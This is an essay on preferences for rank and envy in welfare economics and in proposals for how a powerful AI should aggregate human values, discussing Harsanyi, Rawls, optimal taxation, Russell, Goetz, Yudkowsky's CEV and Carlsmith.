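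Rawls thought only some kinds of envy deserved attention. He imagined people choosing the principles of a just society without being moved by envy, so that none of them would accept less in order to leave others with less. He then asked whether a society based on those principles would provoke so much envy that it became unstable. He called envy excusable when it is a reaction to a loss of self-respect and the person could not reasonably be expected to feel otherwise. A man's envy is excusable if his neighbours treat him with contempt because he is poor, but not if he has everything he needs for self-respect and envies his neighbour's larger boat.

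Rawls also separated envy from resentment, which he regarded as a moral feeling. People who resent having less than others must believe that the others gained their advantage through injustice or wrongdoing. Harsanyi lists resentment among antisocial preferences, but if that belief is true, a planner who dismisses the resentment also dismisses a fair complaint.

The best reply to the objection about self-respect is that a planner can ignore a wish and still count the damage done when it goes unmet. In the status-score model, the planner can drop the term for rank, *as*, and count any illness or lost opportunities caused by low status in the person's material welfare, *m*. He would also need to widen *m* to include damage to self-respect. The man whose neighbours treat him with contempt then has a claim to help, even though the planner gives no weight to any wish to rank above them.

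This reply needs Rawls's distinction because some people lose their self-respect if they are not first, and a planner who counts their injury is still counting the wish for rank. On Rawls's view, the planner can say that people can reasonably expect others to treat them as equals, but not as superiors. Everyone can have equal treatment at once, as Cass argued about citizenship. However, a planner who counts only the injury of being treated as inferior is using the third row of the table, so he will favour equality. That may well be right, but he has reached it by judging which feelings are reasonable, not just by adding up what people want.

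### Respecting what people want

Harsanyi seems especially open to the charge of failing to respect people's wishes, because he also defended preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for that person. Sen and Williams observe that anyone who values personal preferences above external ones gives up welfarism, the view that only people's utilities matter in judging outcomes. Doing so also means giving up utilitarianism, which is a form of welfarism.

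Harsanyi's two principles are compatible if preference autonomy concerns what is good for Ana and the exclusion concerns what other people have a duty to help her get. Satisfying a malicious wish might then be good for Ana without anybody having a reason to do it. But Harsanyi would have to accept that social utility is not the sum of what is good for each person, which makes his theory less simple than it first appeared.

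William James, quoted at the front of the essay collection *Preferences*, offers a less restrictive standard. He thought that any creature's demand ought to be satisfied unless another creature has a conflicting demand. A wish to outrank someone will nearly always conflict with someone else's demand, so his standard doesn't automatically support satisfying it. But James gives no reason to ignore the wish, and where nobody objects, his standard supports it.

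Ignoring rank can make everyone worse off by their own standards. In the earlier example, Ana gets 0.6 from being better at chess and Ben gets 0.6 from being better at running. Suppose the time and money they spend competing at the chess and running clubs takes 0.2 from each of them. Both gain 0.4 overall, but a planner who leaves out rank would count only the losses and close both clubs.

Chang avoids this result by giving the Pareto principle priority over the exclusion of objectionable preferences. If everyone prefers one outcome, society should prefer it too, whatever their motives. The planner excludes objectionable preferences only when people disagree and somebody asks for that protection. Ana and Ben can therefore keep their clubs, and the ten members of the caste can still object to the system that the other 1,000 people want.

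#### Heath's charge of inconsistency

Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected to Harsanyi's earlier step of replacing people's actual preferences with their true ones. Harsanyi's impartial observer is supposed to judge each person's situation by that person's own tastes. Heath argued that if the observer must also decide which tastes are true, he has to choose between a reasonable and an unreasonable version of the same person, and he can do so only by his own standards. Heath thought this made the theory inconsistent and a threat to liberty. He asked whether a government could force people to accept a reasonable price for their property, buy sensible insurance or visit the dentist twice a year.

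In his 1992 paper, Harsanyi gives an example that helps answer the charge that the observer imposes an outside standard. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, although only medicine A would cure him. If he knew the facts, he would ask for A. An observer who prefers A for Ron is relying on Ron's own wish to recover. This reply is good when someone has made a factual mistake, but weaker when the observer has to decide how much reflection is enough.

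It also doesn't follow that anyone may force Ron to take medicine A. Harsanyi thought utilitarians should give some value to free personal choice in itself. He was discussing how strict moral rules should be, but people who dislike burdensome moral rules presumably also dislike laws that require them to see a dentist.

Heath's charge can extend to envy and sadism, although he was not writing about them. The reply about Ron does not help there, because a fully informed person may still be envious. Harsanyi has to defend excluding envious and sadistic preferences by appealing to goodwill, a standard from outside the envious person's preferences. This complicates the theory, but it is inconsistent only if he also claims to use no standard except what each person wants.

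### Two governments and one tax

Whether a social judgement counts preferences about rank may matter less in practice than these arguments suggest. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares two governments that set income taxes for people who care about relative consumption. The welfarist government respects that concern, while the paternalist one gives it no weight. Both can vary the marginal tax rate, the tax on an extra dollar of earnings, from person to person.

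As a simplified example of the survey formula, suppose *γ*, the share of the benefit of an extra dollar that comes from moving up relative to others, is 0.4 for everyone, and each worker can earn $10 by giving up an hour of leisure worth $7. Without a tax, each works the extra hour because she gains $3 by doing so. But when everyone works it, each also loses $4 from the rise in other people's incomes, and ends up $1 worse off.

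The welfarist government counts the whole $10 as a benefit to the worker, then subtracts the $4 of harm that her higher income does to others. The paternalist government ignores both that harm and the $4 of her benefit that comes from getting ahead. Both conclude that the hour's pay is worth $6, less than the leisure she gives up for it. A marginal tax of 40 per cent leaves the worker with $6, so she chooses the leisure, and both governments therefore set that tax.

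A 2014 working-paper version of *Paternalism against Veblen* shows that the two governments' tax formulas coincide if people compare themselves with the average and all care equally about relative consumption, or if they compare themselves only with others of their own type. Some differences remain when the government cannot observe how much people are able to earn, because taxes must then also discourage able people from working less to pass as less able. Even so, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman find that the two governments' rules are often very similar, and their simulations produce similar tax levels and amounts of redistribution.

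The simplified model also shows how the governments could disagree. Suppose two groups are of equal size, but one is richer. Each group gets its own tax payments back in equal lump sums, so the tax changes only the incentive to work.

| Whom people compare themselves with | *γ* of richer group | *γ* of poorer group | Welfarist tax: richer, poorer | Paternalist tax: richer, poorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
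| The average of everyone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% |
| Their own group | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20%, 60% | 20%, 60% |
| The average of everyone | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40%, 40% | 20%, 60% |
| The richer group, by the poorer group only | 0 | 0.4 | 40%, 0% | 0%, 40% |

The welfarist government taxes people for the harm their income does to others, while the paternalist government taxes them for working to get ahead. In the last row, the harm comes from the incomes of the rich, but it is the poor who work to get ahead, so the governments tax opposite groups. Real comparisons may be somewhat like this if people compare themselves more with those above them than with those below, as Boyce, Brown and Moore's results suggest. The close agreement between the two governments therefore depends partly on whom people compare themselves with.

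The welfarist approach applies to more than status. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2023) use a later model that covers almost any concern with other people's consumption, and show that the best marginal tax is the sum of two parts. One part is for redistribution, and the other equals the value of the harm or benefit that a person's extra consumption brings to others. A government following this rule would tax a rise in income that causes envy and, other things being equal, put a lower tax on one that pleases other people.

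### Russell's machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has raised the same question about machines that act for many people. *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates these principles and adds that machines should respond to human values and needs "whatever they are".

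Russell's 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, make an exception. They list nastiness among the complications of real human beings and propose to "zero out negative-altruism preferences", which are preferences that other people be worse off. The examples are sadism and pride or envy. The slides give no argument for grouping these motives, but the survey formula, *u* = *x* − *γy*, suggests one. Other people's average income, *y*, has a negative weight, so a machine could raise a proud person's utility by making others poorer. The same is true of a sadist, except that the others must also suffer from their poverty.

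*Human Compatible* seems to take a more tentative position. In a reply to the book, the AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout summarised it as "perhaps down-weighting motivations such as envy" to reduce the problem of everyone wanting positional goods. This would give envy less influence without removing it. The reason is also different, since it is that not everyone can have what they want, rather than that envy is hostile. That is a good reason for a machine not to use resources on contests that leave no one ahead. But down-weighting envy does nothing about positional goods in Hirsch's sense, such as a stretch of coast that a hundred people want for swimming.

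A machine would also need to be precise about what it sets to zero. The workers in the earlier example can each earn $10 by giving up leisure worth $7. If the machine removes only the negative weight on other people's income, leaving *u* = *x*, it values each worker's extra hour at $10 and helps them all to work longer. Every one of them ends up $1 worse off. If it removes the whole comparison, *γ*(*x* − *y*), leaving (1 − *γ*)*x*, it values the hour at $6 and lets them keep their leisure. The first method repeats the mistake of excluding envy while counting pride, because it removes each worker's dislike of falling behind but keeps the part of her desire for income that comes from wanting to be ahead.

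Even with the right formula, the machine has to find out how much of a person's behaviour comes from a concern with rank. Under Russell's principles, it learns from what people do, but people with different motives often do the same thing. If a mother adds a bedroom for a new child and the machine mistakes her for a social climber, it will give the bedroom no weight.

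## Can everyone's values be preserved if some people want to rank above others?

Russell's slides would have a machine ignore pride and envy. In 2010, Phil Goetz had argued that a machine built to preserve human values may not do this, and that it must fail if it doesn't. He was writing about "friendly AI", a name for an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape society and designed to act on what people value. His argument applies to anyone with the same task, and has five premises and a conclusion:

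1. Some people want a high rank for its own sake.
2. Not everyone can rank high, so these people cannot all have what they want.
3. Nobody can avoid the problem by saying that what they really want is something else.
4. An agent that has to preserve human values may not correct them.
5. Nobody can give everyone the experience of high status without giving someone low status.
6. Therefore, no agent can give everyone what they value and leave their values unchanged.

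Goetz also claimed that an agent that tried to satisfy only wishes for rank would take society in a completely different direction from one that tried to satisfy only wishes for things. He concluded that people already differ in what may be the most important way values can differ, and that reconciling all human values is not much easier than reconciling all possible values.

Two people who both want to be first also both want air to breathe. Writing about AI often uses the imaginary example of a machine whose only goal is to turn all matter into paper clips. Such a machine would compete with both people for the air. The wish for rank makes human values hard to combine, but including the machine's goal as well would make the task much harder.

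### Evidence from celebrity memoirs

Goetz took his evidence from the memoirs of the actor George Hamilton and the film producer Robert Evans. Some of the rich people in these books had no opinion about how long a yacht should be but wanted theirs to be the longest. Others wanted to be able to arrive at a famous hotel at three in the morning and have the head chef woken to cook them five courses. Goetz thought such people reveal what humans want, because everyone else is too constrained by need and convention to show it.

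One problem is that people who become famous have often spent years trying to, so they probably care more about status than most. Goetz admitted he had not done a study or survey. But his argument requires only that a few people want rank for its own sake, and two memoirs are some evidence that such people exist.

One reader of Goetz's post objected that behaviour shows what moves people, not what they would value after considering all the moral arguments, and that few celebrities have considered them all. Goetz replied that people's actions specify what they value in a way that their thoughts can't. Another reader said that people who think they have worked out their values by reflection are often the most confused about them. Goetz and the second reader may be right about how to predict what people will do. But people can behave in ways they wish they didn't, and it is not obvious that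 a machine should preserve the wants behind that behaviour.

### Does anyone want status above everything else?

Another reader doubted that anyone values status enough for it to outweigh everything else. He thought that a middle-class person today has a far better life than a king had in 4000 BC, and that a powerful AI could improve life by much more than that. Goetz guessed that 75 per cent of people would say they would rather have been the king, though he gave only even odds that the true figure was between 25 and 95 per cent.

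A third reader suggested Kim Jong Il as an example, since he could have made himself and North Korea richer by opening its borders but would have lost power. Others answered that he was giving up little comfort because he already had fine cognac and some 20,000 films. He might also have feared that losing power would endanger his life. The example therefore does not show that he put status above everything else.

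The sceptical reader's argument that evolution does not allow large, complex differences between people's basic motives is not a strong reason to think that such people don't exist. Some monks give up sex and property for life, so people can put one aim above very common desires. The surveys and experiments described earlier cannot settle the question either.

In the status-score model, the top-ranked person in a group of 1,000 scores 999, and would score 0 if everyone ranked equally. If her weight on rank is 0.1, a move to equality lowers her utility by 99.9 units, so she is better off overall if her material welfare rises by 100. Enough wealth can compensate anyone whose weight on rank is finite for losing rank, but not someone who puts rank above everything else.

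Goetz could accept all this and keep his conclusion, since a person who is better off overall may still lack something she values. But that would make his conclusion less alarming, because nobody today has everything she values.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Goetz's readers were partly debating a plan for powerful AI that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also account for how people would influence each other as they developed. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point, to be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes were for something better.

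In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone trying to give Fred what he wants should not simply hand him box A. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the wish to kill Steve out of Fred's extrapolated volition because Fred would come to reject it.

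Goetz's ban on correcting values does not obviously cover giving little weight to a wish for rank. If a woman is ashamed of needing to outrank her friends and hopes to grow out of it, a machine that gives the need little weight is following her own wishes, as with Goodin's smoker. But if someone is content to be ambitious and would remain so after any amount of reflection, extrapolation would not change his wish, just as it would not change the choice of a Fred who already knows which box holds the diamond.

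#### What happens when wishes conflict

The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes "cohere", meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. This differs from a majority vote because a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted blocking an action to be easier than winning support for it, and he required more agreement to steer the world towards one particular future than to rule one out.

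Suppose each of 1,000 people wants to be first. Any proposal to put one of them first has one supporter and 999 opponents, so the machine does nothing. Yudkowsky observes that the hatreds of opposing groups cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Wishes for first place also cancel out, even when nobody wishes anyone else harm. But the 1,000 might all agree that no competitor may poison another, and the machine could enforce that rule without otherwise interfering in the contest.

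If people's wishes don't cohere about anything, Yudkowsky says the machine must not force them to. Its designers could let it try a few other reasonable definitions of wanting, but if those failed too, it should stop. His plan avoids Goetz's conclusion because it doesn't promise that everyone will get what they value. One of Goetz's readers defended friendly AI in the same way, saying it only has to improve on how things are now.

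A more serious worry is that most people might agree to put a few at the bottom. Yudkowsky admits that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He suggests a possible safeguard, a "Last Judge", who is a person who could look at the outcome and stop the machine but not change its plans. In the earlier example of a caste system, the ten people at the bottom would then depend on one person's conscience.

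A later critique, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, suggests another protection, which is to give each individual meaningful influence over whether the machine adopts preferences that refer to her. The ten members of the caste would then have a say in whether it adopts the other citizens' wish to be above them.

Every wish to outrank Ben refers to Ben, so this rule would give him some influence over all such wishes. If that influence were a veto, he could stop Ana from ever ranking above him at anything. A more moderate version might treat him as having agreed to her wish if he freely joins her chess club and can leave. People born into a caste could not be treated as having agreed in this way, because they did not choose to join it.

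### Would reflection bring people to agree?

Goetz mentioned Elizabeth Taylor as someone who made outrageous demands. One reader thought that, after reflection, she would understand that not everyone can have high status, and that she and others like her would then have to settle on a compromise.

People who want to rank above others are unlikely to compromise just because they understand that not everyone can. Runners in a race know that only one can win, and each still tries to. People need a further reason to compromise, such as concern for the others or a need for their cooperation.

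In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls the idea that most people's values would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He notes that many people want pleasure and status for themselves and those close to them. These wants might fade on reflection, or they might "saturate", so that people who had enough would mostly care about wider concerns. But he thinks these claims also need evidence.

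Saturation would help more with some wants than with others. Someone who wants a comfortable house may stop caring about houses once she has one, and builders can provide one for everybody. Someone who wants a place in the top half of a ranking may also stop caring about rank once she gets there, but only half the people in the ranking can get there.

Even if everyone's values converged completely, people might still be in conflict. Immanuel Kant joked that King Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V were in harmony because both wanted Milan. If everyone came to value only being first, their values would be alike in one sense, but they would be in constant conflict. To avoid this, people have to converge on values that don't refer to the person who holds them, such as a wish that whoever plays best should win.

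Carlsmith also describes how people who seem to agree can want very different things. A utilitarian who wants to maximise pleasure and one who wants only to minimise suffering will agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. This supports Goetz's stronger claim better than his memoirs do, because it suggests that human values might conflict with each other almost as badly as they would with those of a paper-clip machine.

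But the conflict over rank is that bad only if someone has the power to remake everything. Carlsmith points out that people have never all shared the same values, and that they live together partly because laws and limits on power stop anyone from imposing their own on the rest.

Agreement may still be likely even if few arrangements would satisfy everyone. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to make them. Ambitious people might likewise find an arrangement they could all accept if they looked for one together, but they will not find it if each aims only for first place.

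### Preserving a wish without granting it

In his next essay, Carlsmith argues that a decent agent gives some weight to what others want, even if what they want seems pointless to the agent. He imagines kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paper clips and keep boxes of them in their gardens. A liberal society leaves them alone, because what they do with their own property is their own business. He calls a preference about what other people do in their own sphere a "meddling preference". He does not think every preference deserves to be satisfied, and gives sadism as one reason.

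Someone who wants to own the largest house in the street can extend her own house or try to stop her neighbours from extending theirs. Extending her own is mostly her own business, although her neighbours may feel worse off, but trying to stop them is meddling. A machine could leave her free to build without helping her stop her neighbours from building.

Societies already let people pursue many wishes without guaranteeing that they will be satisfied. People are free to propose marriage, for example, but the other person may refuse. A rejected suitor doesn't get what he wanted, but nobody has corrected his values. A machine could likewise preserve the wish for rank by letting people compete for it. Goetz's argument shows that the machine cannot satisfy every such wish, but not that it has to change or ignore any of them.

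### Keeping the existing ranking

The people now at the top might block any plan that made everyone equal. One reader therefore suggested that the machine satisfy every non-positional want as fully as possible and preserve the existing ranking for each positional want.

Suppose A, B and C each have material welfare of 10 and rank in that order. If all three give rank a weight of 1, their utilities are 12, 10 and 8. If the machine raises everyone's material welfare to 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged, their utilities become 102, 100 and 98. All three gain, and even someone who cared only about rank would lose nothing.

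However, this comparison ignores C's chance of rising. Suppose she had an even chance of replacing A at the top and would otherwise stay last. Her average score would have been 0, but the machine has fixed it at −2. The extra 90 units of material welfare more than make up for this loss, but if C cared only about rank, the plan would make her worse off.

The plan also rewards whoever is on top when it begins, including dictators. Some rankings cannot be frozen without ceasing to reflect ability or holding other people back. A machine could let a chess champion keep her title forever, but it could keep her the best player only by stopping others from improving.

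#### Status in a society without scarcity

The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that a century later people would work only about fifteen hours a week, but he allowed that the desire to feel superior to others might be insatiable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom returns to this desire in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what people would live for if technology could meet all their material wants without human labour. He notes that a desire to have more than others could survive any amount of wealth, and could give people a reason to keep striving after they no longer needed to work.

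In such a society, fewer people would need rank to get other things, so those who still competed for it would be more likely to want it for its own sake.

They would also be harder to compensate. In an earlier example, A gave B four units of material welfare to change places with her. If B already had all the material welfare he could use, A could offer him only rank in some other field or something else that was still scarce.

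### Taking turns

People could take turns at the top instead of keeping one ranking forever. If three people rotate equally through scores of 2, 0 and −2, each averages 0, the same as in a permanent tie, so someone who cares about her average rank gains nothing by taking turns. If negative scores count double, taking turns is worse than a tie, because each person's average falls to about −0.67.

Taking turns works better for people who want to have been first at some point. A club of 1,000 members can make each of them president for a day in less than three years. But the honour is likely to mean less when everyone has it, as Hirsch said of status symbols. And if Ana wants to be the best chess player, calling her champion for a day doesn't help, because the title doesn't make her play any better.

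Goetz mentioned a stranger version, in which people travel at close to the speed of light so that they experience more time at the top than at the bottom. At about 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, a traveller ages one year while ten years pass at home. If two rivals took turns to travel while the other ranked first, each would live through ten years on top for every year below. Goetz also suggested drugs that heighten the pleasure of high status and dull the pain of low status. Both methods still leave someone ranked low, but they shorten the experience or make it less painful. The rivals might also get little satisfaction from outranking someone light years away.

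### A false belief that one ranks high

If people want only to feel that they are first, nobody has to be below them. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes an experience machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person inside it would believe that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse the machine, because we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just to have the experience of doing so.

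Such machines could let everyone feel that they ranked first at the same time. Goetz rejected this kind of solution. He reasoned that if consciousness is a product of computation, only the formal properties of people's values matter. In his view, one of those properties is that someone must lose, so removing it would destroy the value.

This argument is mistaken because experiencing high status is different from having it. Ana's brain can represent Ben as below her when he isn't, or when he doesn't exist, as happens when someone dreams of winning. So even if consciousness is a kind of computation, the experience doesn't require anyone to rank low, although actually ranking high does.

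Goetz's description of status-seekers makes his position harder to defend. He said that some people would rather keep pressing a lever that gives them another hit of status than use their status to get something else. If they want the hit, an experience machine can give it to all of them. The machine can't satisfy them all if they want others to really be below them, but then the lever is a misleading comparison.

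People probably differ in whether they want real rank or only the experience of it. Carlsmith says that a decent number of people, including friends of his, would accept lives inside experience machines, while Yudkowsky thinks that a future without contact with reality would have lost nearly all its value. We could ask each person beforehand whether she would mind if her admirers weren't real, and offer the machine to those who wouldn't. But its designers would have to make sure that the admirers had no feelings, or they would have created the low-ranking people that the machine was supposed to make unnecessary.

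### Artificial subordinates

The reader who expected a compromise also suggested creating "fake people" to take the low places. In the status-score model, adding a being who ranks below a group of *n* people raises each person's score by one and gives the being a score of −*n*, so the scores still total zero. But if the being does not care about rank, its low score does not reduce its utility, and people's total utility from rank rises by *n* times their weight.

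The table shows what happens to A, B and C as the machine adds beings that all share last place.

| Number of beings | A's score | B's score | C's score | Each being's score | Total for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 9 |

If a planner adds three beings at the bottom of the ranking, even C has one more being below her than above her. If people really cared about this difference, the planner could make them all as happy as he liked by adding more beings.

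That seems too easy, probably because most people don't want to outrank just anything. A chess player can already beat a weak computer program as often as she likes, but this doesn't make her feel higher in status. C also still ranks below A and B, so if she wants to be first among people, no number of these beings will help her.

The beings could give C what she wants only if they were enough like people for her to compare herself with them. Hegel made a related point in 1807 about a master who wants recognition but cannot be satisfied by his slave's, because he does not regard the slave as an equal. A being that C respected might satisfy her more, but it would also be more likely to mind being last. If it put as much weight on rank as everyone else, its loss would exactly cancel the others' gains.

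A designer might try to create beings that people respected and that were still content to come last. Some people may already be like this. But creating a class of people to rank beneath everyone else looks like the caste system again, even if its members don't complain. Such beings would also not satisfy a champion who takes pride in her title only because her rivals wanted it too.

### Changing the number of people

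Goetz remarked that for an average utilitarian, who wants the highest possible average wellbeing, the best solution is probably to kill everyone painlessly except one man and one woman. He chose one of each because he assumed that people want to rank above others of their own sex.

Suppose that being first is worth 1 and any other place is worth 0. In a single ranking of *n* people, the average value per person is 1/*n*, which is 0.001 for 1,000 people and 0.5 for two. If only one man and one woman remain, and men and women are ranked separately, both are first and the average reaches its maximum of 1.

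This depends on counting only first place. With status scores, the average is zero for any number of people, so removing people doesn't raise it. It also depends on averaging only over the survivors. An average utilitarian who counts everyone who ever lives would still include the dead, whose lives would be shorter and probably worse. A total utilitarian has no reason to kill anyone either, because first place adds 1 to the total however many people there are, while each death removes whatever else that person would have enjoyed.

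The average can also be raised without killing anyone. If 1,000 people split into 500 pairs and compared themselves only with their partners, 500 would be first and the average would be 0.5, the same as for two survivors of a single ranking. Goetz's remark is therefore a better objection to averaging over survivors than to the wish for rank. Averaging over survivors also favours killing anyone whose wellbeing is below average, whatever that person values, provided the death doesn't make the others worse off.

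### Changing the want itself

The last possibility is to make people stop wanting to rank above others. Goetz thought this would defeat the purpose of a machine that was supposed to preserve human values. He asked what would determine which values the machine may change, if it may change this one.

One answer is that a machine may change people's values if everyone affected would accept the change by their present values. In the earlier example, two neighbours each valued having the larger house at 15 and having the smaller one at −15, and both ended up at −10 after paying for extensions. Suppose a machine offers to remove the wish for a larger house from both at once. Neither would then build, and their houses would remain equal, which each values at 0 by their present standards. Both would therefore gain 10, so each has a reason to agree.

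The offer has to cover both neighbours. If only one gave up the wish, she would stop building while the other went ahead, and by her old standards she would end up at −15. Goetz's reader had this kind of joint compromise in mind when he suggested that people might edit their deepest goals together. A tax on extensions would produce the same result without removing the wish, so people who value their own ambition might prefer the tax.

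Neither argument persuades someone who is already ahead and can easily stay there. Suppose one neighbour has the larger house and the other can't afford to build. The owner of the larger house is at 15, and by her present values she gains nothing from giving up her wish to have the larger one. The other neighbour would be glad if they both lost that wish, or she might prefer to lose only her own, since she would then stop minding the difference. The machine could remove only her wish without changing the owner's values. But if the other neighbour would rather keep her ambition, the machine has to leave her dissatisfied or change her against her will.
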